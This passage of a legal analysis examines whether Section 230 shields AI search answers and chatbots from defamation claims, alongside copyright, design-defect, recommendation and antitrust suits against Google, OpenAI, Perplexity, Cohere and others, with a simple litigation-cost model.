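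Google could make a better Section 230 argument for other parts of the overviews. One passage gave an employee rating of 4.0 out of 5 from Glassdoor and other review sites, and another described customers' complaints about damaged roofs. If reviewers supplied these details, a court that examined each statement separately might protect Google from liability for them but not for the sentence about the attorney general.

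Wolf River Electric also complains about Google's search suggestions, which included "Wolf River Electric lawsuit". Google says that such suggestions reflect searches people have made, and courts protected similar features in *Obado* and another case. Selecting this suggestion allegedly produced an AI overview with a false account of the lawsuit. Google has a much stronger claim to immunity for the suggestion than for the overview, although both led users to the same accusation.

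The accusation then spread to Reddit, where a user wrote in February 2025 that the attorney general was suing Wolf River. The company believes the post relied on Google's overviews. A later overview could quote the post accurately and cite a genuine third party, even though the claim had started with Google's own software. A court that looked only at the immediate source would miss where the claim began.

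Wolf River says it lost customers as a result. In March 2025 one customer ended a $150,000 contract after the chief executive explained that the statements were false. A non-profit cancelled a solar project worth $147,400 and a smaller lighting project. Google displayed a note that "Generative AI is experimental", but the complaint says users saw it only if they clicked "Show more".

Volokh considers the case much stronger than some earlier AI libel suits because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and has evidence of financial loss. A private plaintiff generally does not have to prove actual malice to recover for provable losses. Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million in a letter to Google, and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million.

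No court has yet decided whether Google is responsible for the overviews. Google tried to move the case from state to federal court in June 2025, but it had missed the deadline, which was 30 days after it received the letter in March. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) reports that a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota state court on 9 January 2026. As of early December 2026, no later ruling had been found, nor any argument by Google that Section 230 protects it in the case.

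James Keene's suit in Chicago also involves a citation that allegedly did not support the text. Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, says that in May 2025 Google stated he was serving a life sentence without parole, "according to Wikipedia", but that the Wikipedia article did not contain the claim. Google also allegedly stated that he had murdered three women.

In September 2026 a federal judge let part of Keene's defamation suit against Google proceed, and Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). Keene says that he first complained to Google in May 2025 and that the company privately apologised, but that false statements continued until at least late September 2026. He uses this to argue that Google acted with actual malice. If Section 230 applied, his complaints would matter much less,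 because under *Zeran* a provider keeps its immunity even after being told that a statement is false.

Bot Mutiny reports that Google defended the overviews as starting points for research and pointed to a warning that AI may make mistakes. In a January 2026 brief, apparently in the same case, Google told a Chicago judge that ordinary users would not believe the overviews conveyed facts, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). The judge found that he could not settle the matter on a motion to dismiss because the parties disputed whether a warning had appeared.

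Sergii Grybniak's suits against Google and X are about a smaller distortion. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had accused him of fraud and of selling unregistered crypto tokens. A federal court found that he had broken the registration rules but left the fraud allegations for trial. He then settled without admitting or denying them. Grybniak says Google's AI and Grok generated statements that a court had found him responsible for fraud or deceptive conduct.

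The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) examines one of Grok's answers, which attributed the finding of fraud to the SEC "and a federal court ruling". Volokh thinks the reference to the SEC seems quite true but the reference to the court, which Grok apparently added, seems wrong. Quoting the SEC's announcement would probably have avoided the error, because the announcement described the fraud claims as allegations. Volokh notes that newspapers often face suits over this kind of overstatement.

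He counted Grybniak's suits as the eighth and ninth of their kind in US courts. Because there are so few cases and most are at an early stage, their results are weak evidence of how often such claims succeed.

A German court has answered the question of attribution more directly, in a ruling reported in June 2026. Google's AI Overviews had confused two Munich publishers with other companies and linked them to scams. According to ASIS (2026), an association of security professionals, Google did not correct the information after the publishers sent a cease-and-desist letter. Reason's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* reports that the Munich Regional Court issued a temporary injunction and treated Google as directly responsible because an overview is Google's own content and more than a list of search results. *Google to challenge German ruling saying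 it is liable* (Foo, 2026) reported on 12 June that Google would appeal. The ruling is preliminary and does not bind American judges, but its reasoning resembles what a plaintiff would argue under Section 230's third condition, since the overview contained claims that appeared in none of the search results.

### Which companies have relied on Section 230

Meta has relied on Section 230 most openly, in cases where outside advertisers supplied at least part of the content. Companies sued over their own chatbots or search summaries have more often used other defences, at least at first.

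| Case | Output at issue | Company's use of Section 230 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bouck v. Meta* | AI-written advertising copy | Meta raised it and lost on the pleadings | Meta won under securities law in June 2026 |
| *Suddeth v. Meta* | Advertisements spread by algorithms | Meta raised it and won | The judge dismissed the case in March 2026 |
| *Starbuck v. Google* | Chatbot answers | Google left it out of its motion to dismiss | The case can proceed to discovery |
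| *Wolf River v. Google* | AI Overviews | No known argument | The case returned to state court in January 2026 |
| *Keene v. Google* | AI Overviews | The reported arguments concern disclaimers | Part of the case is proceeding |

Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, also left Section 230 out of its motion to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit a mother filed in Florida after her teenage son's suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. In May 2025 the judge declined to hold at that stage that the output was speech, and let most of the claims proceed.

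OpenAI defended *Walters* without Section 230, but in November 2025 it reportedly included the law among its defences in *Raine*, a case brought by the parents of a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. Defendants often list every defence they might later need, so this does not show that OpenAI expects to win on that ground.

xAI, the company behind Grok, has also gone to court as a plaintiff. It sued to block a Minnesota law against "nudification", the use of AI to create fake nude images of real people. On 4 September 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the suit continues, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). A ruling of this kind is provisional and does not make xAI liable for any particular image.

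No appellate court appears to have decided whether Section 230 protects text that a company's own generative AI has written, and the current cases may not settle the question soon. Google has not yet made that argument in *Starbuck*, and Meta won *Bouck* on other grounds. The Ninth Circuit's August 2026 ruling that Section 230 gives no right to avoid a lawsuit may cause further delay, because a company that loses on the defence in a western state will usually have to wait until the case ends to appeal.

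## Claims that Section 230 does not block, even for quoted content

Suppose an AI search tool answers a question about Baxter Roofing by printing eight paragraphs of a newspaper's investigation, word for word and under the newspaper's name. Baxter would have little chance of winning a defamation suit against the operator, because the newspaper wrote all of it. But the newspaper could sue the operator for copyright infringement, and Section 230 would be no defence.

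Under subsection (e)(2), Section 230 does not "limit or expand any law pertaining to intellectual property", so it does not block copyright or federal trademark suits. Courts disagree about whether this exception also covers state-law rights, such as a person's right to control the commercial use of their name and face. In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), the Ninth Circuit limited the exception to federal intellectual property law. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held that the exception includes state intellectual property law and let a Philadelphia newsreader sue over advertisements that used her photograph.

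### Fair use and the length of a quotation

Copyright protects an author's wording but not the facts. Anyone may report that the attorney general sued Baxter, but a company that copies the reporter's sentences needs permission or a defence. The usual defence is fair use, which requires courts to weigh four factors:

1. **Purpose.** A copy that serves a new purpose, which courts call transformative, does better than one that serves the same purpose as the original. Commercial use can count against the defendant.
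2. **Nature of the work.** Factual writing gets less protection than fiction.
3. **Amount.** Courts consider how much the defendant copied and how important that part was.
4. **Market effect.** Courts ask whether the copy replaces sales of the original or of licences to use it.

No fixed number of words is always safe to quote. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled against a magazine that had printed about 300 words from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoir. The words came from the most important part of the book, and *Time* then cancelled its deal to print an excerpt.

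Search engines have often defeated copyright claims by arguing fair use. Google scanned millions of books without permission and showed users snippets about an eighth of a page long. The Second Circuit held in *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015) that this was fair use, partly because Google had limited the snippets so that they could not substitute for the book. But in *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), a trial judge in New York rejected the defence for a news-monitoring service that sent subscribers the opening of each article and a passage around their search term. Few subscribers clicked through, and the judge concluded that the service replaced the articles. A court could object to an AI answer on the same ground if it saves the user from opening the page.

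Henderson and colleagues describe the resulting conflict as a "Catch-22". Relying more explicitly on particular pages weakens a system's fair use defence, but relying less on any single page weakens its claim to immunity. If the operator rewrites the newspaper's paragraph, the newspaper has a weaker copyright claim, but the operator becomes responsible for any qualification that the rewriting drops.

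A company can avoid part of this conflict by quoting briefly. A one-sentence quote can be attributed to its author as easily as a ten-paragraph one, so quoting more adds copyright risk without adding much immunity. But a short excerpt is also more likely to mislead, as Google's seizure answer did when it left out the heading "Do Not Do This".

A company can also pay for a licence. AOL bought its share prices from a vendor in *Ben Ezra* and kept its immunity when some were wrong. A company that licenses a newspaper's archive could likewise copy the articles with permission and still name another provider of the information. But Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, argues that licensing content on the scale of the internet is impossible.

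### A quotation tool that lost over its training

The legal research start-up ROSS Intelligence made software that answered lawyers' questions by quoting passages from about ten million judicial opinions, which anyone may copy, and wrote nothing of its own. The company still lost a copyright case over its training material, as Montgomery-Reeves (2026) explained for the Third Circuit on 29 September in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*.

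ROSS had hired a contractor to write about 25,000 memos to teach the software which passages answer which questions. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages, labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters editors write for the company's Westlaw database. A trial judge found that ROSS had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes, and the Third Circuit agreed that this was not fair use. ROSS had used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's and meant to compete directly with it. ROSS had advertised its service against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched to ROSS.

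Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's treatment of merger, the doctrine that denies copyright to wording when an idea can be put in only a few ways. A headnote that closely follows a judge's language is an obvious candidate for merger. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for a group that represents copyright owners, Madigan (2026) expects the court's reasoning to hurt generative AI companies too. But Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case.

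### Suits over retrieved and summarised articles

The fullest ruling so far on the output of a retrieval system came in November 2025, in a suit by 14 publishers against Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses. Cohere's Command models can fetch outside pages and use them in an answer. *News publishers win first round of copyright claim against AI start-up Cohere* (Tobitt, 2025) reports that the publishers submitted 75 examples, of which 50 allegedly included verbatim copies and 25 mixed copying with close paraphrase. When someone typed "Tell me about the unknowability of the undecided voter", Command allegedly returned eight of the ten paragraphs of a *New Yorker* article with very minor changes.

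Cohere asked Judge Colleen McMahon to dismiss most of the publishers' case, but she let all of it proceed. She accepted that Cohere may republish the facts in an article, but thought a jury should decide whether Command had copied too much of the publishers' expression. The publishers also complained of "substitutive summaries", according to Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025). If courts accept that such summaries infringe copyright, a company that paraphrases could face copyright claims and also have a weaker claim to Section 230 immunity than one that quotes.

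Cohere would still have faced an intellectual property claim with retrieval turned off. Loeb & Loeb report that without retrieval, Command often responded to a request for a specific article by inventing one and attaching the publisher's name. McMahon also let a trademark claim over these fabrications proceed. She found it plausible that readers would take them for real articles, particularly because publishers had announced licensing deals with other AI companies. The intellectual property exception therefore also covers some text generated without retrieval, although the claim there concerns false attribution rather than copying.

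The case was still at the evidence-gathering stage in 2026, when a magistrate judge ordered the publishers to hand over their newsroom policies on AI (Law360's *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies*). McMahon ruled on whether the complaint stated valid claims, not on whether Cohere's copying was fair use.

Perplexity's "answer engine" writes replies from retrieved pages and cites them. The company faces the largest group of suits over this kind of product, and the owners of *The Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Post* sued first. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Dow Jones & Company Inc. v. Perplexity AI Inc* (2025), Perplexity draws its answers from a database of articles, websites and journals it considers trustworthy. In August 2025 a Manhattan judge refused to dismiss that suit or move it to California, but she ruled only on where the case should be heard.

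In its complaint against Perplexity, Britannica (2025) alleges that the AI company copies web pages, feeds the copies to its model, and repackages them in answers that are often "verbatim or near-verbatim reproductions, summaries, or abridgements". On this theory, an operator can infringe copyright before it shows anyone an answer, because fetching and storing a page also makes a copy. Stricter limits on quotation would address only the copying in the answers.

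In a February 2026 motion against *The New York Times* and the *Chicago Tribune*, Perplexity argued that its users' queries were responsible for any infringing answers and denied "any volitional conduct by Perplexity", according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits* (2026). Volitional conduct means, roughly, doing something that itself causes the copying. For example, a customer who makes copies on a shop's photocopier is usually responsible for them, not the shop. The comparison is weaker for an answer engine because the user supplies only a question, while Perplexity's software finds the article and writes the reply.

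By April, Perplexity was also arguing that the newspapers had failed to identify infringing outputs for "nearly every asserted copyright". MLex's *Perplexity AI moves to dismiss LLM output claims* (2026) reports that the company cited the Supreme Court's recent decision in *Cox v. Sony* to dispute the claim that it had contributed to its users' infringement. As of early December 2026, no fair use ruling had been found in any of the Perplexity suits.

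Perplexity's citations may have helped the publishers suing it. A citation helps an operator show under Section 230 that someone else provided the information, but it also lets a copyright owner see which page the operator used. James Rubinowitz, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *News Outlets’ Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat*, said Perplexity had probably "shot itself in the foot" by citing its sources. Copyright owners get no such evidence from a model that generates its own text without citations.

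In its lawsuit, CNN accuses Perplexity of copying more than 17,000 stories, videos, images and other works. The law firm Knobbe Martens thinks a fair use defence could fail because Perplexity allegedly sought a licence, did not get one, and used the material anyway. US law allows damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work that the owner registered in time, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. If all 17,000 works qualified separately, the total would be between $12.75 million and $2.55 billion. The number of qualifying works may be much lower, but a plaintiff who claims these damages does not have to prove its losses, whereas a defamed business often does.

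### Why copyright law may favour free generation

The most closely watched fair use decision will come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, who is handling about a dozen combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide the main questions without a trial, and on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). OpenAI argues that its models learn from articles instead of reproducing them. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the US government is among those who support fair use for training.

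The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, offered a brief on 29 October in support of neither side. It argued that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. Under this approach, a chatbot that fetches pages would have to follow their licences (Rijo, 2026, *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*). For Wikipedia, that mainly means giving credit.

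If courts adopted Wikimedia's distinction, copyright law would favour systems that generate their own text, which Section 230 disfavours. A company could train a model on articles and have it generate answers without retrieving them, with little copyright risk, but it would have no immunity if an answer contained a made-up accusation. If the company instead retrieved and quoted the articles, its immunity would be stronger, but it might need permission from each publisher. Sag's defence of training would also do little for a tool designed to repeat its sources, because he argues that courts should judge how transformative a model is by its outputs under realistic conditions.

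A company can also face claims over how it obtains the pages. In December 2025, in a case brought by the publisher Ziff Davis, Stein held that OpenAI had not broken the rules against circumventing technical protections when it ignored robots.txt, a file that asks automated visitors to stay away. But another Manhattan judge let most of Reddit's case continue against SerpApi, a company accused of scraping Reddit's content to sell to Perplexity (Law360, *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*). In the Ziff Davis case, Stein also confirmed that a plaintiff can state a valid copyright claim over AI output (Sookman, *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*).

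### Claims about the design of a product

A plaintiff can also try to avoid Section 230 by suing over how a product works instead of what it displays. *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) is the leading example. Snapchat offered a "Speed Filter" that let users add their current speed to a photo or video. Many users allegedly believed the app would reward them for exceeding 100 miles per hour. In 2017, three young men in Wisconsin died when their car left the road at very high speed, shortly after one of them opened the filter. The parents of two of them sued Snap for negligent design.

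The Ninth Circuit let the suit proceed because the parents were treating Snap as a manufacturer with a duty to make a reasonably safe product, and Snap could have met that duty without changing or removing anything its users posted. The filter was also Snap's own creation. But the court said the parents could not blame Snap for publishing other users' videos of themselves speeding, even if those videos had encouraged the boys. In 2022, Georgia's highest court allowed a claim over the same filter to go ahead. Henderson and colleagues cite that case as an example of product claims outside Section 230.

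The Massachusetts suit over Instagram extends this approach to features that organise and deliver other people's posts. Meta argued that a publisher's decisions include how, when, for how long and to whom to show information. According to Crowell & Moring, the state's highest court rejected that broad view of publishing in April 2026 and found that the alleged harm came from the features, not from any particular post.

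The state also accuses Meta of saying that it kept younger children off Instagram while refusing to invest in methods that worked. Such a claim concerns the company's own statement. An AI search company could face a similar claim if it advertised its answers as faithful to their sources while knowing that they often were not, even if every sentence in those answers came from a third party.

The seizure answer is a more promising basis for a design claim against an AI search tool than the false accusation against Alder. A person injured after following the answer could allege that Google built software that separated instructions from their headings, failed to test it on emergencies, and could easily have shown the heading. They would not be blaming the medical website. Google would answer that the claim still treats it as a publisher, because words on a page caused the injury. In *Lemmon*,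 by contrast, the filter could encourage speeding even if nobody posted a picture.

The injured person would have a better chance under the Massachusetts reading than in a court that takes Meta's broader view of publishing. They would also have to show that product liability law covers an answer. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* became so ill that they needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that its publisher had no duty to check them. The court treated aeronautical charts differently because pilots use them as technical tools, more like a compass than a book.

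A plaintiff would therefore describe the search tool as something people use to find safe instructions, while the company would compare it to the encyclopedia. In May 2025, the judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* took a position between these, treating the chatbot app as a product for claims about defects in the app but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it.

Alder would have more difficulty. It could say that the operator negligently designed software that confuses one company with another, but its injury is the damage a false statement did to its reputation, which is what defamation law addresses. Even the Massachusetts court accepted that immunity does not depend on "how a claim is pleaded", so relabelling the claim as a design defect would probably not remove the immunity if the statement came from the blogger. If the operator's model generated the statement, Alder could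 avoid Section 230 without relabelling the claim.

### When choosing content is a service's own speech

*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) threatens Section 230 protection for quotation more directly, because the Third Circuit treated selecting a video as speech. TikTok had shown a "Blackout Challenge" video to ten-year-old Nylah Anderson on her personalised "For You" page, and a trial judge had dismissed the case under Section 230.

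The Third Circuit revived it by relying on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court case decided about two months earlier. Florida and Texas had tried to limit how large platforms moderate posts. The Court explained that a platform engages in its own expression when it chooses and arranges the posts in a feed, so the First Amendment protects those choices. The Third Circuit reasoned that TikTok's recommendations were therefore TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 did not cover because it protects only information provided by someone else.

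If the reasoning in *Anderson* also applied to a retrieval system's choice of a passage, exact quotation would lose much of its advantage over paraphrase. *Obado v. Magedson*, one of the decisions that protect search snippets, comes from a trial court in New Jersey, where *Anderson* is now binding.

The judges limited their opinion in a footnote. They explained that TikTok had promoted the video without any specific request from the child, and wrote that if she had found it through the search function, TikTok might look more like a repository of other people's content. That reasoning helps an AI search tool that answers typed questions, but the tool would be more like the "For You" page if it chose passages using a profile of the user or offered answers that nobody had requested.

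It is also unclear how much of a recommendation becomes the service's speech. An operator that places the blogger's post at the top of the page may communicate that the post is relevant to the question. That message could be true even though the accusation against Alder is false. A featured answer communicates more than a ranked link because it suggests the passage is correct. *Anderson* was not a defamation case, so the judges did not have to distinguish between recommending a statement and making it.

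Judge Paul Matey, who agreed with only part of the decision, would have narrowed the immunity further by denying it to services that knowingly distribute harmful material. His approach would reject *Zeran* and bring back something like the rule in *Cubby*, so an operator that kept quoting the blogger after Alder complained could be liable.

Critics object that the Third Circuit drew the wrong conclusion from *Moody*. Publishers choose what to publish, and Section 230 bars courts from treating a service as the publisher of other people's information. If every such choice made the information the service's own speech, little would remain of the immunity, and Prodigy's decisions about its message boards would again count against it. The statute's definition of an access software provider even includes tools that "pick" and "choose" content. *Moody* also concerned the First Amendment, not Section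 230, and the Supreme Court expressly left aside feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Eric Goldman wrote that the decision had in effect repealed Section 230 in the Third Circuit.

Several other courts have protected recommendations, including the Second Circuit in *Force v. Facebook* (2019). In *M.P. v. Meta* (February 2025), the daughter of a man killed in the 2015 Charleston church shooting alleged that Facebook's algorithm helped radicalise the gunman. The Fourth Circuit held that arranging and sorting other people's posts is part of publishing them. In July 2025 a divided New York appeals court dismissed claims against social media companies over a racist mass shooting in Buffalo. The majority rejected *Anderson* and said that if recommendations were the companies' own speech, the First Amendment would protect them instead. Judge Seeborg also followed the more protective view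 when he ruled for Meta in *Suddeth*.

The First Amendment limits the liability that a company that quotes would face under *Anderson*. Without immunity, the company would still have the ordinary defences to a defamation claim, and a public figure such as Robby Starbuck would still have to prove actual malice. A private business such as Alder would usually have an easier task, because the common law treats someone who repeats a libel much like the person who first made it. Whether a court follows *Anderson* or the decisions against it could therefore determine whether Alder can sue over an exact quotation at all.

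### Antitrust suits over AI Overviews

Publishers have also challenged AI answers under competition law, so far without success. Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, and the education company Chegg alleged that Google's AI Overviews had reduced their traffic and revenue. They argued that Google used its power in search to make publishers let it use their pages in the overviews if they wanted to appear in ordinary results. Section 230 was not the obstacle, because the suits concerned Google's own dealings with publishers.

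Judge Amit Mehta dismissed both cases on 30 September 2026. Rao (2026) reports in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* that Mehta found the companies had described only an expectation that Google would send them visitors in return for free content. "But an expectation is not an agreement", Mehta wrote. In March, a federal court had dismissed similar suits by two newspaper companies.

Mehta said he was not "unsympathetic" to publishers but thought Congress or regulators might be better placed to help them. Quoting publishers instead of paraphrasing them would not have resolved their complaint, because a reader who gets the answer from a quotation has as little reason to visit the website as one who reads a summary.

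## What the immunity is worth to a company choosing a design

A company that cannot claim Section 230 immunity may still win a defamation suit. OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI* in May 2025 without relying on Section 230, but only sixteen months after the court refused to dismiss the case. A company with immunity can hope to have the case dismissed before discovery begins. The immunity is worth what the company saves through early dismissal, and it favours quotation only to the extent that quoting makes early dismissal more likely.

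### A simple model of the cost

The expected cost of one lawsuit is roughly:

Expected cost = C1 + s(C2 + qD)

C1 is the cost of a motion to dismiss, and s is the chance that the suit survives it. C2 is the cost of discovery and trial, q is the chance that the company then loses, and D is the damages it would have to pay.

Suppose, for illustration, that a motion to dismiss costs $50,000. If the suit survives the motion, discovery and trial cost another $500,000 and the company has a one in ten chance of losing $2 million, for an expected $700,000. If the company's system only quotes, perhaps one suit in ten survives, and the expected cost per suit is $50,000 plus a tenth of $700,000, or $120,000. If the system generates answers and six suits in ten survive, the expected cost is $470,000 per suit, which is $350,000 more.

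Courts have decided too few AI cases for anyone to estimate the two survival rates. Legal costs are easier to find. Engine, an advocacy group for startups, asked lawyers for its 2019 survey, *Primer*, what it cost to defend websites against claims over users' posts. A motion to dismiss typically cost $15,000 to $40,000 and could reach $80,000. Defending a case through discovery cost between $100,000 and $500,000 or more. Engine supports Section 230, and most of the lawyers could only guess at the later costs. The table uses the survey's lowest and highest figures alongside the invented ones.

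| Assumptions | Quoting (s = 0.1) | Generating (s = 0.6) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $120,000 | $470,000 | $350,000 |
| Motion costs twice as much | $170,000 | $520,000 | $350,000 |
| Discovery and trial cost twice as much | $170,000 | $770,000 | $600,000 |
| Damages, or the chance of losing, are twice as high | $140,000 | $590,000 | $450,000 |
| Damages are $110 million | $1.2 million | $6.95 million | $5.75 million |
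| Engine's lowest legal costs | $45,000 | $195,000 | $150,000 |
| Engine's highest legal costs | $150,000 | $500,000 | $350,000 |

Both companies pay for the motion, so its price does not affect the gap between them, but the survival rate affects it a great deal. If nine in ten suits against the generating company survived, the gap would grow from $350,000 to $560,000. Legal fees add more to the gap than damages do until the damages pass $5 million. The row for $110 million uses the lower end of what Wolf River Electric claims from Google, and at that level damages account for nearly all of the gap.

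Many false answers would do far less harm. If an AI answer costs Alder Roofing one $20,000 job, the operator would rather pay Alder $20,000 than spend $500,000 on lawyers. Engine found that startups facing trial almost always try to settle, even when they would probably win, because each side pays its own lawyers whatever the result. The model therefore overstates the cost of small claims that settle early. But a company known to settle may attract more of these claims, and immunity lets it refuse to pay them.

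If its first motion fails, a quoting company can also seek early summary judgment, a ruling on facts that neither side can seriously dispute, which is cheaper than going to trial. Engine suggests that this works best when a case depends on a narrow question, such as who posted a passage. A company that logs what its software copies could answer that question with one document. Limited discovery costs about $30,000, and the legal work costs another $30,000 to $70,000. Most courts discourage a second summary judgment motion, so a company that loses the first may have to settle or go to trial.

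The total also depends on how many people sue. At an extra $350,000 each, the nine AI libel suits that Eugene Volokh counted would cost the industry about $3.2 million more than if every defendant had quoted third-party content. Google could easily pay that. Engine notes that defending even a frivolous claim can cost an early-stage company more than the business is worth. If Section 230 does push anyone towards quotation, the effect should be strongest on small companies.

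### How OpenAI won without immunity

*Walters* began when Frederick Riehl, a journalist, was researching a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, against the attorney general of Washington state. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). Then he gave it a link to the document. ChatGPT replied that it could not open links. After several more attempts, it described a complaint accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from the foundation, though the real complaint did not mention him.

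OpenAI moved to dismiss the case, and the Gwinnett County Superior Court denied the motion in January 2024 without giving reasons (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint*). In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment on three grounds, each sufficient on its own.

Her first ground was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have understood the answer as stating "actual facts" about Walters. Riehl had received warnings in ChatGPT's output that it could not read the document and that the lawsuit was too recent for its training data. OpenAI's terms of use also included a warning about errors. Riehl had seen ChatGPT produce made-up information before, had the real complaint to check against, and knew within about ninety minutes that the accusation was false.

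AEI, a Washington think tank, thinks the ruling encourages AI companies to be open about their products' faults. The ruling could also let companies warn users instead of quoting sources, which would cost almost nothing and leave the product unchanged. But Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that courts will keep giving disclaimers so much weight as people come to trust AI more. The homeowner who reads that the state sued Alder has no complaint to check the answer against and no reason to suspect it was made up, particularly if it cites a newspaper.

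The second ground was that Walters had not shown fault. Even a private person must usually show negligence, here that OpenAI had taken less care than a reasonable publisher in its position. Walters offered no evidence of what such a publisher would have done. He argued that it was negligent to release a product that OpenAI knew would make mistakes, but Cason answered that this would make the company liable for every error, however careful it had been. OpenAI's expert called its efforts to reduce errors "industry-leading", and Walters offered no expert of his own. Because he was a public figure on gun rights, he also had to prove actual malice, which he could not do without first showing negligence.

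This part of the ruling and Section 230 favour different designs. A company can show care by fetching documents, checking each sentence against them and correcting reported errors, and it can do all of this while paraphrasing. Section 230 protects an exact quotation of a blogger's lie even if the company checked nothing. Without immunity, a company still has a legal reason to ground its answers in sources, but much less reason to use the sources' exact words.

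Goldman points out in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that OpenAI is large enough to set the industry's standard and so will probably always meet it, while smaller companies may not. Arguing over what the standard is, and whether a company should have adopted a newer technique, also makes a case more expensive.

Damages were the third ground. Walters admitted in his deposition that the answer had not harmed him and that he was not seeking compensation. He could not get punitive damages either, because Georgia law required him to ask OpenAI for a correction first and he never did.

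Wolf River can cite cancelled contracts as evidence of harm and is probably not a public figure, so a court could accept all of Cason's reasoning in *Walters* and still rule against Google. Judges elsewhere also need not follow *Walters*, because it is a trial court's decision under Georgia law.

Goldman thought the case was too weak for Walters to have brought, but it survived a motion to dismiss and involved at least six defence lawyers from three firms. Goldman suspects two of them charge more than $2,000 an hour. At $2,000 an hour, the model's $500,000 for discovery and trial would pay for 250 hours. A defendant in a suit over generated text may also need an expert on how developers train models, which hosts of users' posts would seldom have needed. Engine's figures are therefore probably too low for cases like this one.

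Some defendants avoid court through arbitration instead. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* reports that the man whom Microsoft's Bing confused with a convicted terrorist had to take his claim to private arbitration in October 2024. Arbitration requires an agreement between the two sides, so a company cannot count on it against a stranger such as Alder.

Without immunity, a company also has to take complaints more seriously. The law firm Quinn Emanuel advises AI companies to set up a procedure for them because "Ignoring notice is a bad fact." Courts ordinarily judge fault at the moment of publication, so a complaint should not count against a statement published before it arrived. But a chatbot may repeat the accusation the next day, when the company already knows about the complaint. A service that *Zeran* protects can save the cost of staff and investigations. The model omits this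 saving because it counts only lawsuits.

### No early appeal when a judge denies immunity

Immunity saves money only if the trial judge recognises it in time. The Ninth Circuit decided what happens when the judge does not in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, on 10 August 2026. Thousands of plaintiffs, including states and school districts, had accused Meta and other social media companies of designing addictive products. The trial judge found that Section 230 blocked some of their claims but let others continue, and Meta appealed at once.

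Federal courts normally allow one appeal, at the end of a case. EPIC, a privacy group, explains that without this rule, parties could drag out a case by appealing each decision. A narrow exception allows an immediate appeal if a ruling conclusively settles an important question separate from the merits and a later appeal could not correct it. Meta argued that a wrongful denial of immunity meets the last condition, because a company cannot regain its right to avoid a trial after the trial has happened.

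Judge Jacqueline Nguyen rejected the argument because she read Section 230 as giving no such right, only a defence to liability, which an appeals court can still enforce after judgment. She noted that Congress has expressly granted broader protection elsewhere, as in an antitrust statute that spares defendants "the cost, burden, and risk of discovery and trial".

Meta's best textual argument relied on subsection (e)(3), which provides that "No cause of action may be brought" under state laws that conflict with Section 230. The next words also forbid liability, so Meta reasoned that the first phrase must add freedom from being sued. Nguyen replied that Congress may have wanted to cover suits for court orders as well as for damages, or may simply have repeated itself. Her reading gives the phrase less meaning than Meta's does. But the Supreme Court requires a guarantee against trial to be explicit,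 or at least to protect some very important public interest, and a sentence about conflicting state laws is a rather indirect way to give one.

She also found that Meta failed the other two conditions, because the trial judge had let some claims continue only "for now", and because deciding whether a claim treats Meta as a publisher requires examining the claim itself.

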